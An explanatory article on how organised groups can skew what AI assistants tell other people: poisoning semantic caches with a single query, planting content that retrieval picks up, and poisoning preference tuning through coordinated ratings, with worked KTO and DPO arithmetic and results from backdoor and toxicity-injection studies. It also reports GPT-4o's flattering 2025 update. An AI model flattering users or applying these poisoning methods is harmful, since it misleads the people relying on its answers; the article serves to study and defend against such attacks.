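# Coordinated manipulation of language-model answers through mass queries, ratings and planted content

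## How requests and posts can change what an assistant tells other people

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a language model to answer questions, often after searching the web. What an assistant tells one person can depend on what other people have asked, how they rated the replies, and what they published on pages the assistant searches. Organised groups can exploit this by recruiting people, opening accounts or publishing pages. A company may do so to get assistants to recommend its product, or a government to get them to repeat its version of a war.

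Putting a question to a language model does not change the model. If a hundred thousand people ask whether a certain politician is corrupt, the model is no more or less likely to give the next person any particular answer. David C and Paul J addressed a common worry about privacy in *ChatGPT and large language models*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in March 2023. They explained that a model does not automatically absorb what people type into it and offer it to others. Mass queries can affect other people's answers only if another part of the system keeps something from them. The same article warned that providers do store queries and will "almost certainly" use them at some point to develop the service or the model.

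A language model consists of code and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence with its last word missing: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. Each round of training adjusts the weights slightly to improve them, and after millions of sentences the model usually predicts "right", "around" or "back". After release, the model uses its weights to answer queries without changing them. Because several words could fill the gap, the choice among them is partly random, and the same question can get different answers on different days. A changed answer may therefore be due to chance rather than a manipulation campaign.

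Users can influence an assistant's answers within their own conversation. The model processes the conversation each time it replies, so a leading question or a pasted document affects the replies that follow. This effect normally stays within that user's account. A screenshot of a startling reply shows only that one person got the assistant to write it, perhaps after an hour of coaxing. Other people's answers are being manipulated when a stranger who asks a plain question in a new conversation gets a different answer because of what others did.

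### One query, step by step

When someone asks ChatGPT which magnesium supplement helps with sleep, the assistant may first consult stored information about that user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. This information persists but stays with one account. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, users cannot share memories with each other even within the same company workspace. Strangers therefore cannot add to a user's memory through their own chats, but they might be able to influence it by sending email to a connected mailbox.

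Some products instead keep notes for a whole group. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat program Slack, has a set of notes for each channel that anyone in the channel can add to or change. Claude can also save notes for the entire workspace from any public channel, and it reads those notes in every channel, including private ones. One employee can therefore affect the answers that colleagues get in a channel the employee has never joined.

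A service may also check whether it has already answered the question. To recognise the same question in different words, it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. In a sample from Microsoft, the list for the word "Hello" begins −0.0218, −0.0072, −0.0286. According to OpenAI, a small distance between two lists suggests that the texts are closely related. In an example from the database company Redis, "What's your return policy?" and "How do I return an item?" share only the word "return", but a customer asking either wants the same answer, and a good embedding model places them close together.

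A semantic cache stores past questions and answers. If a new question is close enough to an old one, the cache serves the old answer and the model never runs. Otherwise, the model writes an answer and the cache stores it. One user's query can therefore immediately affect what the next user sees, without changing the model's weights. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes how an attacker can send a query designed to draw out a harmful answer, which the cache then serves to other people. The attack's reach depends on how the operator sets up the cache. Redis recommends caches for help desks, question-and-answer bots and internal company assistants, and suggests isolating customers from one another. Microsoft's sample configuration keeps each subscriber's entries separate and stores an answer for 60 seconds.

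ChatGPT would probably search the web to answer the supplement question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says the assistant rewrites a question into one or more search queries, sends them to outside search providers, reads the results and may then search again more narrowly. A request for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8 might lead to a search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then another about a single compound. The assistant can also use its memory of the user, so a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco if the user has mentioned being vegan and living there. An outsider who wants to influence the answer therefore cannot know exactly which words the search engine will receive.

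The model then writes its answer from the pages that come back. Fetching documents before answering, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets fresh information reach an answer without new training. Outsiders have the easiest access at this step because they write many of the pages. Anyone can comment on Reddit, and almost anyone can edit a wiki. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe how Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, recommended putting glue in pizza sauce. The source was a single 11-year-old joke on Reddit, posted without any coordination.

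Users can rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, and both the rating and the conversation may be used in training. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, chats on personal Free, Plus and Pro plans are shared for training by default, while business customers and developers who build on its models are excluded unless they opt in. Opting out may not keep coordinated ratings out of training, because a user who has opted out but still rates a reply may be submitting the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

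Ratings can enter the weights through preference tuning, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of reply people rated well and less likely to give the kind they rated badly. In the clearest public case, which was accidental, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional signal. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI judged that user feedback had likely amplified the shift, alongside several other changes in the same update. OpenAI's account contains no evidence of an organised group, but it shows that ratings from ordinary users can feed into a model that everyone then uses. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found that a few hundred hostile interactions could plant invented facts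 in a small laboratory model.

Web pages can also affect answers when developers gather text to train their next model. OpenAI trains on public forums, blogs and posts after filtering out spam and other unwanted material. It uses separate crawlers for search and training, and Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Search* quotes the company as saying that site owners can allow the search crawler while blocking the training crawler. A Reddit comment about magnesium could therefore affect answers within days through search, and again much later through a new model's weights.

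### The routes compared

The delay before users' reactions affect the answers other people get varies widely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, turns users' reactions into new weights, tests the result and releases it, all in about five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from user interactions because the signal is noisy, so one person's reactions are normally a tiny part of it. General assistants are updated less often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. Whole new models can take longer still. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, Anthropic justified keeping users' chats for up to five years by saying that models then coming out had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier.

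| Route | Who can write to it | How soon an effect can appear | Who sees it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and conversations used in training | Users of personal accounts who have not opted out; anyone who submits a rating | Hours at Cursor; elsewhere the next update or the next model | Everyone who uses the new version | Restore the earlier weights, or retrain |
| Stored queries and answers | Anyone whose queries reach the same cache | The next similar query | Users of that cache who ask something close enough | Delete the entry or let it expire |
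| Shared memory | Members of the group | The next time the assistant reads the notes | The channel or the whole workspace | Correct or delete the note |
| Personal memory | The account holder; possibly people whose messages reach a connected app | Later chats | The account holder | Delete the note and whatever it came from |
| Retrieved web content | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the search returns | Hours or days, once the search engine has the new text | Anyone whose question leads to the page | Correct or remove the page, or rank it lower |
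| Crawled training text | Anyone who can post where the training crawler reads | The next model trained on the new text, often months or years later | Everyone who uses that model | Filter the text and retrain |

Cached answers, notes and web pages are separate records that somebody can find and delete, but a model's weights contain no such separate records. OpenAI maintains that its models hold no copies of the texts they learned from, only numbers that those texts have shifted. That describes the storage format, and Hillel and colleagues note that other researchers have recovered training data from models. Taking down a web page does not change a model that has already trained on it. Deleting a chat presumably doesn't either, since Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* promises only that a deleted conversation will stay out of future training.

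OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one, which took about 24 hours. It could do so because the fault was conspicuous and the company noticed it within days. A narrow falsehood about one product or politician could go unnoticed through several updates, and restoring the old weights would then lose every improvement made since.

### Many documents, many queries, many accounts

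The term "flooding an assistant" can refer to publishing many documents, sending many queries or operating many accounts, although these activities affect different parts of the system.

The number of documents a campaign needs depends on how many already exist on its topic. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, call a search term a "data void" when little relevant material exists for it, or only bad material. In their example, a search for Harrold-Oklaunion, Texas, a place of roughly 500 people, returned mostly pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Someone who put up a new page with the town's name on it and made a small effort to improve its search ranking could probably have reached the first page of results, but the same approach would be hopeless for "basketball".

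Voids can also open suddenly. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit then began linking the town, and later the gunman's name, with the left-wing label "Antifa". Within hours the false link had affected the first page of search results and reached a *Newsweek* headline. An assistant that searches the web has the same weakness and may make it harder to see, since a fluent paragraph based on two poor pages reads much like one based on two hundred good ones. Even on busy topics, manipulators do not always need large numbers of posts. Zhang and colleagues found that the same few editable pages come up for many differently worded questions, so one well-placed comment can have as much effect as many new pages.

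Sending many queries has the least effect. It does not change the model's weights, and repeating a question adds little in a semantic cache, because once an answer is stored, the repeated question only retrieves it. The number of queries matters when a system counts them. Search suggestions are the standard example. Golebiewski and boyd explain that the more often people search for a phrase, the more likely the search engine is to suggest it to others.

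One person can gain extra influence by opening multiple accounts if a system treats each account as a separate person. Fifty thumbs-up from fifty accounts look like fifty satisfied users, even if one person opened all the accounts. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about networks of computers that check one another's work. Such networks use many participants so that one dishonest participant can do little harm, but this protection fails if that participant can pose as many. Requiring proof of effort from each identity offers only limited protection. Douceur showed that an attacker with ρ times the computing resources of the weakest participant the system must admit can pass as ρ participants. If the system does not test all identities at the same moment, the attacker can pass as any number.

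Developers who train assistants on ratings rely on a similar redundancy when they assume that a large pool of feedback will dilute any one user's malicious ratings. Douceur's impossibility result applies to systems with no central authority to vouch for identities, but the company behind an assistant issues the accounts and can decide how much proof of identity to require before counting two accounts as two people. Stricter proof would not stop real volunteers who have agreed on what to upvote, since each is a separate person with a legitimate account.

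## Using ratings and conversations to change what a model learns

In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, then withdrew it within about a day after users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the research executive Peter Lee apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", but did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that many people believed telling Tay to repeat a phrase also taught it the phrase. Microsoft published too little for outsiders to tell whether Tay learned the phrases, which would have changed what it told other people, or only repeated them in the conversations where users asked it to, which anyone on Twitter could read.

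In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a group could teach a chatbot to be abusive. They studied bots that periodically train on their own past conversations, using the users' lines as examples of how to reply, so a user's insults become training data. They simulated all the users, with other chatbots as ordinary users and automated agents as attackers, and produced 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each of two small bots.

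When the agents put toxic lines into 30% of the conversations, the simpler bot, DD-BART, went on to give toxic replies to 22% of harmless messages. With toxic lines in 1% of the conversations, that figure was about 0.1%, but the bot's toxic replies to abusive messages rose from under 1% to about 14%. A small group could therefore have made DD-BART swear back at people who swore at it, while polite users noticed almost nothing. BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot whose earlier training included conversations chosen for traits such as empathy, gave toxic replies to only 7.6% of harmless messages at the 30% level.

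The agents also tried to make the bots abusive only when a message contained a certain trigger word. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only about 2% of such messages, even when 30% of the conversations were poisoned. When the agents switched to insults that were more alike, the figure rose to 99.5%, because repetition made the association easier to learn. Repetition also makes an attack easier to find, since a developer can search the training data for near-duplicates.

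These attackers had the advantage of writing the text that the bots learned from, whereas someone who clicks thumbs up on a ChatGPT reply can only endorse what the assistant has already written.

### What developers do with ratings

Meta was collecting ratings from the public by 2022. Adults in the United States could chat with BlenderBot 3 on an open website, mark its messages thumbs up or thumbs down, and give a reason for a thumbs-down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes training on conversations and ratings from the first three and a half months.

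The companies behind large commercial assistants now reserve the right to train on users' conversations, though OpenAI excludes its Temporary Chats. When someone rates one of Claude's replies, Anthropic may train on the whole conversation. To protect privacy, it separates the rating from the user's ID before using it, which makes organised raters harder to find. Neither company publishes how many ratings it uses in training or how much weight each one gets.

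*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model, a second model that scores replies, which learned to predict whether users would give a reply a "Love Reaction". Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of real reactions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A developer can therefore learn much about what users will like from a sparse signal. But the reward model had mainly picked up on positive tone, and the researchers warned against using it without separate checks on factual accuracy and helpfulness.

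OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a similar problem. In the training process OpenAI later described, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. What the model learns therefore depends on the weight given to each signal. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including the ratings signal, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

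The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were positive. Its user trials measured, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the trials were a weak check for flattery.

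In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery and said that behaviour problems could block a release even when user trials looked good.

Millions of uncoordinated people had shifted the assistant's manner, though the other changes in the update contributed somewhat. An organised group usually wants something narrower, such as getting the model to repeat a false claim about one company. Whether ratings can teach a model such a claim depends on how training uses them.

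### How a rating changes the weights

OpenAI's method scores new replies during training. Two simpler methods of preference tuning work directly from a fixed set of recorded ratings. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a good or bad mark on each reply, which a thumbs button supplies. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

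Both methods compare the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before training started. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability in the frozen copy. The change in the model's liking for a reply is

r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

If the frozen copy writes a reply 1% of the time and the new model writes it 2% of the time, r is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If the reply has become rarer, r is negative.

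Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For one rated reply, KTO's loss is

1 − σ( f · β · [ r(x, y) − z(x) ] ).

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. z measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the frozen copy on that prompt, and β sets how strongly drift counts. At the start r and z are both zero, so every rated reply has a loss of 0.5. Training can reduce the loss on a reply only by making it more likely if it got a thumbs-up, or less likely if it got a thumbs-down.

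The curve of σ flattens as r grows, which is supposed to stop the model from adjusting to one rating indefinitely. At β = 0.1, the setting Hillel and colleagues used in *LLM Hypnosis*, it flattens slowly. If a reply has become 22,000 times as likely as it was and z is still near zero, the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.27, and its slope is still almost four-fifths of its starting value.

DPO's loss for a pair is

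−log σ( β · [ r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ] ),

where y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one. Only the difference between the two counts. The loss can fall because the preferred reply became more likely, or because the rejected one became much less likely. It can even fall while both become rarer, as long as the rejected reply drops faster. A model can therefore learn to rank a planted claim above the truth and still write something else altogether when a person asks an ordinary question.

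### Making a model waver between two answers

A user who wants to plant a falsehood has to get the model to write it first. Hillel and colleagues assumed an attacker with no special access, who chooses the prompts and the ratings but cannot write the replies. They therefore told the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and rewarded it when it picked the false one.

The arithmetic for two answers shows why this wavering helps. Suppose the model gives the planted answer with probability p and the true answer with probability 1 − p. A thumbs-up on the planted answer raises the model's internal score for it, with a force proportional to 1 − p. When p is already close to 1, the answer has little room to become more likely and the rating changes almost nothing. But the user can give that thumbs-up only when the planted answer appears, which happens with probability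 p. The expected push from each query is therefore proportional to

p × (1 − p).

The average push per query, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. A model that is equally likely to give either answer therefore learns about 25 times as much per query as one that is nearly certain to give the same answer each time. If the user also gives a thumbs-down whenever the true answer appears, the average push doubles, because the true answer appears with probability 1 − p and each thumbs-down adds a push of size p.

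Hillel and colleagues also attribute the advantage to choosing prompts for which r is close to zero, but r is zero for every prompt when training begins, so it cannot distinguish the wavering prompts. The product p(1 − p) explains the advantage better. It also implies that wavering reduces the number of queries needed more than the number of ratings. A group willing to ask a question a hundred times could wait for a false answer that appears 1% of the time, and a thumbs-up on that rare answer would push the model harder than one on an answer it gives half the time. Sending many queries can matter here, but only because somebody chooses which replies to reward.

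The models mostly followed the prompt. GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, a similar model that the team used for its main experiments, gave it 68% of the time. The team tested only whether GPT-5 would vary its answer as prompted, and did not train it on the results.

The team mixed false and ordinary feedback into training sets that usually held 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The ordinary examples came from a public collection of rated replies on many subjects. The planted content included an imaginary African animal called a wag, a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index, and a habit of writing code that skips a security check when connecting to a website. After training, the team asked the model about these subjects without the instruction to choose at random. In some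 tests, the model chose between a true and a false statement. In others, it answered an open question of the kind a person would ask, and a second model judged whether the answer contained the planted content.

| What the ratings rewarded | Test | Poisoned examples | All examples | Answers with the planted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal | Choice of two | 200 | 2,000 | 5% before; 51% or 65% after, depending on the prompt |
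| Fake financial news | Choice of two | 200 | 2,000 | 34% before; 81% after |
| Fake financial news | Choice of two | 100 | about 10,100 | 73% after |
| Insecure code | Choice of two | 200 | 2,000 | 53% after |
| Insecure code | Open request | 200 | 2,000 | 60% after |
| An imaginary animal or fake news | Open question | Up to 2,000 | Up to 5,000 | The model went back to its earlier answers |
| Invented facts | Open question | 5,000 | 10,000 | 16% after |
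| An imaginary animal, using DPO | Choice of two | 200 | 2,000 | 11% |
| An imaginary animal, using DPO | Open question | 200 | 2,000 | 5% |

The higher figure for the imaginary animal, 65%, came from prompts that also contained the question an ordinary person would later ask, which presumably tied the rewarded answer more closely to that question. The model's score on a short general-ability test covering many school and university subjects stayed at around 60%, so a developer watching only such scores would see nothing wrong.

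A model guessing between two statements would choose the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore means that the model went from nearly always rejecting the wag's existence to choosing at chance. The 200 ratings had a real effect, but the model was still far from consistently choosing the false statement. The 65% result and the fake news result are both above chance, although the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack, so the rise to 73% is a gain of 39 percentage points.

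### How much the honest ratings help

The 73% result suggests that a large pool of feedback may not outweigh a few malicious users, since 100 poisoned examples still worked among 10,000 clean ones. Across the team's experiments with fake news, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned examples all push the model the same way on the same subject, while ratings on unrelated subjects push in other directions and don't affect the planted claim. They link this to earlier evidence that the number of malicious documents in training text matters more than their proportion.

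But the clean examples were about other subjects, and a thumbs-up for a good cake recipe does nothing to counteract a false claim about the S&P 500. On a live service, many people ask how the stock market is doing, and some of them would give a thumbs-down to a false crash or a thumbs-up to the correct figure. Those ratings would directly counteract the attack, but the experiment did not include them. Its result probably applies best to subjects that few people ask about, where honest ratings are scarce. On popular subjects, the old assumption about dilution may be more accurate than the 73% figure suggests.

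Hillel and colleagues say that every reply in their experiment came from the model, but their appendix describes a script that assembled the training records from prompts, prepared replies and labels. They had checked separately that models would produce the planted sentences when prompted. The script is a reasonable way to simulate an attacker's conversations, but the experiment did not test whether the records would get past an account system or a filter, or whether a developer would choose to use the ratings.

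### Where the attack was weak

People usually ask assistants open questions, and on those the attack mostly failed. The team ran 45 trials with different amounts of data. For the imaginary animals and the fake news, the model kept giving its earlier answers even with as many as 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. Only a preliminary run in which half of 10,000 examples were poisoned had a visible effect, on 16% of answers, and an ordinary user could hardly supply half of all the feedback.

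The model could learn the false statements. When the researchers wrote them directly into the training data, without any instruction to choose at random, it repeated them in 93% of open answers. But training with the contrived prompt did not carry over to plain questions, apparently because the model had learned only what to say when someone offers it that choice.

When the target was insecure code, by contrast, 60% of the programs the model wrote on request left out the security check after 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings more easily strengthen a habit the model already has than teach it something new. Small models have been trained on plenty of code that skips the check, but not on any text about a wag. If the explanation is right, getting a model to recommend one well-known brand over another may be easier than teaching it an invented fact, because it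 already names each brand sometimes. Hillel and colleagues did not test this, and it would be the most useful next experiment on commercial manipulation.

The attack was also weaker when the model was trained with DPO instead of KTO. With the same 200 poisoned examples, the planted claim reached 11% in the choice between two statements and 5% in open answers. The paper doesn't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase. Either way, the results are far below the 51% and 65% under KTO, so Hillel and colleagues' description of the two methods as "comparable" is hard to accept.

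*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in DPO, even though the attackers supplied both replies in each pair and did not have to get the model to produce them. They wanted the model to speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. When they poisoned 10% of the pairs, the attack worked on 30% of test prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. One possible explanation in the paper, which DPO's formula also suggests, is that training widened the gap in probability between the two replies without making the planted one likely enough to appear.

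The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis*, which Hillel and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, claims somewhat more than these numbers support. It states that a single user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes" and that the effects hold under both KTO and DPO. The code results support a strong version of the warning. The claim about planting facts holds mainly when the model has to choose between two prepared statements, and the claim about DPO rests on a small effect. The team trained each model once and then tested it, so these tests don't show whether the changes would persist in a public assistant, where further training might erase or reinforce them. The results suggest that a few hundred ratings can make a small model favor one thing it might already say over another, if the developer trains directly on those ratings.

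### Poisoning with prompts alone

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, examined an attack that requires no ratings from the attacker. In the setup it considered, users supply only prompts, the developer's model answers them, and a reward model scores the answers. The attackers searched for prompts that led to toxic answers which the reward model mistakenly scored as good, and added a politician's name to each prompt. Training then reinforced the toxic answers and linked them to the name.

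Poisoned prompts made up 1% of the data. In the strongest result on Llama 2 with seven billion weights, the average toxicity score of replies to prompts containing the name rose from 0.078 to 0.254. Chen and colleagues reported increases of 26.5% to 226.9% across their settings. They tested with comments that people had already labelled toxic, so the figures do not measure how toxic the replies to ordinary questions about the politician would be. Their reward models were small public classifiers for toxicity or sentiment, and the attack exploited the classifiers' mistakes. A company with better reward models would give attackers fewer such mistakes to exploit.

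Chen and colleagues estimated that two to ten attackers would be enough, because users of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had contributed about 38 prompts each to training sets of 4,000 to 20,000. ChatGPT's users now send far more prompts, and an attacker cannot know which conversations a developer will pick. The study also found that the attack worked only with prompts carefully built to fool the scoring, not with randomly chosen prompts containing the name. On this evidence, a hundred thousand people asking whether a politician is corrupt would teach the model nothing in particular, even if the developer trained on every question.

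A reward model can also absorb some of the damage when attackers control the ratings. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), a small share of malicious ratings corrupted the reward model, but the attack carried through the later reinforcement learning only when that share was larger than the researchers thought practical. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* trains the model on the ratings themselves, so it doesn't test this protection. The process OpenAI described is closer to one with a reward model, and it used user feedback as one signal among several. There, ratings that favor a false claim about one company would have to affect a general score, which would then compete with signals for correctness and safety. Flattery was easier to reinforce because users' preference for agreeable replies shows up in ratings on every subject.

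### Evidence from assistants in public use

No published experiment shows that mass queries or coordinated ratings have moved a production assistant towards a chosen claim, and the real cases don't establish it either. An organised group targeted Tay, a public chatbot, but there is no reliable account of what the bot learned. The GPT-4o update showed no sign of coordination, and it included other changes, so the effect of the ratings alone can't be isolated. Cursor's rapid retraining shows that the route exists in a commercial product, but nobody has reported a group using it to steer the model.

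There is even less evidence that mass queries can change what a model learns than that mass ratings can. A question does not show which answer the asker wanted, so something else has to push the model towards that answer, such as a thumbs-up, a reward model's mistake or a bot that copies its users' lines. Developers may train widely used assistants on conversations in ways they have not described, and a follow-up such as "no, that's wrong" could then act as a rating, but no public test has measured this.

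The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because the people best placed to find an effect work for the developers. A company could train two copies of a model, add a set of coordinated ratings to the data for only one, and compare their answers to the same open questions. Outsiders can rate replies and wait for the next update, but they cannot see whether their ratings were used in training, and the update will contain many other changes. Laboratory studies avoid these problems by simulating the service, but the simulation introduces its own errors. Cursor trains on real users partly because models that imitate users introduce such errors, and the studies by Weeks and by Hillel had no real users.

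### Filtering ratings before training

The most direct test of a filter for ratings comes from Meta's earlier work on its chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) divided users into "helpers", who gave honest feedback, and "trolls", who did not. The researchers reasoned that someone who gives one malicious rating will probably give more, so they judged feedback partly by the user's record and gave less weight to suspicious users. When half the users were trolls, this method did much better than ordinary training. It also did better than filters that looked at each example separately, and it lost little performance when everyone was honest.

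The method works better against a single user who rewards hundreds of false answers than against a coordinated crowd. If a thousand volunteers each submit one bad rating among their ordinary ones, no single record looks suspicious, and the developer has to notice that unrelated people are rewarding the same odd claim. Anthropic separates ratings from user IDs, so any check on a person's record would have to happen before that step or use a substitute for the ID. Anthropic also does not combine a user's ratings with that user's other conversations.

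Developers can instead filter by content. Weeks and colleagues filtered the training data with a toxicity detector, which cut DD-BART's toxic replies to abusive messages from 61% to 6%. When the attackers swapped words for synonyms until a different detector no longer flagged the abuse, the rate rose to 37%. Adding a second filter on the bot's replies reduced that to 18%. Perspective API, a widely used commercial detector, caught only 17% of the toxic lines at its recommended setting, so the team had to make it much stricter.

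False claims are harder to screen than insults, because a made-up interest rate looks just like a real one. But the basic attack in *LLM Hypnosis* does leave a trace, because the model copies the planted sentence from the prompt. Weeks and colleagues discarded simulated replies that shared too long a run of text with the preceding conversation, to keep their bots from repeating themselves. The same check on rated replies would probably catch the imaginary animals and the fake headlines. It would be less effective against the insecure code, where the attack worked best, because the prompt asks for the flaw but the model writes the program itself. Neither team tested such a filter against coordinated ratings.

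## Queries that are stored and reused: search suggestions, answer caches and memory

Search engines have reused people's queries for years. When someone types "online backup free download" into Google, it suggests longer searches, based mainly on what other people have searched for. Companies have sold places among these suggestions by repeatedly entering the search a client wants suggested.

### Buying a place in the search box

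In *Game of Missuggestions* (2018), Wang, Mi and colleagues collected 114 million pairs of a typed phrase and a suggestion from Google, Bing and Yahoo over three months in 2017. They had no access to the search engines' logs, so they trained software to recognise suggestions that looked bought. Such a suggestion typically named an obscure product that hardly appeared in the results for the original phrase. For "online backup free download", Google suggested adding "strongvault", the name of a program that installed adware. Strongvault did not appear in the top 100 results for the original phrase, while Norton, which Google also suggested, appeared often in the top 20.

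The software flagged about 383,000 suggestions as manipulated. They made up 0.48% of the suggestions from Google, 0.37% from Bing and 0.2% from Yahoo. The team checked a sample of 1,000 by hand and confirmed about 95% of the software's classifications. But the reviewers looked for much the same signs as the software, so both could have mistaken a little-known product that many people really had searched for as manipulated.

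Better evidence comes from the companies that sold the service. Wang and colleagues found prices from about a dollar a day on Chinese search engines to a flat $2,500 on American ones. One seller hired people around the United States to search for a phrase and then click on the client's website. Another gave clients software that searched for other clients' phrases in exchange for points. A third, iXiala, gave clients a script for their websites that made each visitor's browser send searches in the background. About 10,000 websites carried the script.

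The team bought a campaign for a phrase of its own, and within a month the phrase was first in the list of suggestions. The website the team had set up recorded visits from 102 computers, at an average of 5.4 visits a day, or roughly 160 in a month. The number of searches may have been higher, since some workers may have searched without clicking through. This is direct evidence that repeated queries can change what a live search engine shows to other users, and that a modest number can be enough. But it was a single campaign, presumably for a phrase that few other people were searching for, and a campaign about a famous politician would have to compete with many more genuine searches.

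The bought suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 for legitimate ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the team watched for only three months. A suggestion may also sustain itself. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) describes a feedback loop in which people click a shocking suggestion out of curiosity, and the log records their clicks as further searches for it. In the 12 months after Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil", the number of such questions was about 10% lower than in the 12 months before. Other things may have changed in that time, but the drop suggests that the suggestion had prompted some of the searches.

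AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reports that some companies hire poorly paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to search for other terms until an embarrassing suggestion drops down the list. Embarrassing suggestions can also arise without a campaign. In 2010 a French appeals court ordered Google to stop suggesting "arnaque" (scam) after the name of a distance-learning company. Google argued that users' own searches had produced the suggestion, but the court held Google responsible.

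Google bases its search suggestions on searches from the same region and in the same language, according to *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (Pradel, Haak and colleagues, 2024). This limits the reach of any one campaign. In June 2019, after Angela Merkel had trembled visibly at a public event, the suggestions for her name included her health in Germany and France, but not in Portugal or Dutch-speaking Belgium. A group that wants to change the suggestions Germans see therefore has to search from Germany, or appear to. The sellers could arrange this by recruiting workers wherever the client wanted.

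Hiemstra proposed building search suggestions from the clickable text of links on web pages instead of query logs. The test used searches that AOL customers had typed in 2006. A method scored 1 if it listed the person's full query first, 0.5 if second, and so on. After three letters, suggestions from the log scored 0.135 and those from links scored 0.066. After two whole words, the links scored higher, 0.415 to 0.354. The comparison probably favors the links, because they came from half a billion English web pages, while the log covered only about two months of searches at one company.

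Hiemstra concedes that even a perfect version would only shift the manipulation elsewhere, because people can manipulate links too. Some sellers were already manipulating web pages. Wang and colleagues found promoted phrases on 2,928 hacked websites.

### How one query leaves a wrong answer in a cache

A search suggestion only offers someone a question, whereas a semantic cache gives the next person a finished answer. To decide whether a new query matches a stored one, the cache usually compares their embeddings by cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b, that is

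cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The cache reuses a stored answer only if the score is above a threshold.

The experiments in *Similarity Is Not Validity* used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.90 for reusing a stored answer. Two ways of asking for the name of John Adams's wife scored 0.996, so the second person would rightly get the first person's answer. But the score measures only how alike two questions are, not whether the stored answer is right or fits the new question.

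In one of the paper's examples, the attacker asks when a man named Samuel Blackwell died and adds a false year to the question. The model repeats the year in its answer, which is cached. The added year hardly changes the query's embedding, so when someone later asks the question without it, the two queries have a similarity score of 0.974. The cache returns the planted date, and the model, which would have answered the second question correctly, never runs. The attack takes a single query and doesn't require the attacker to open accounts or win a majority.

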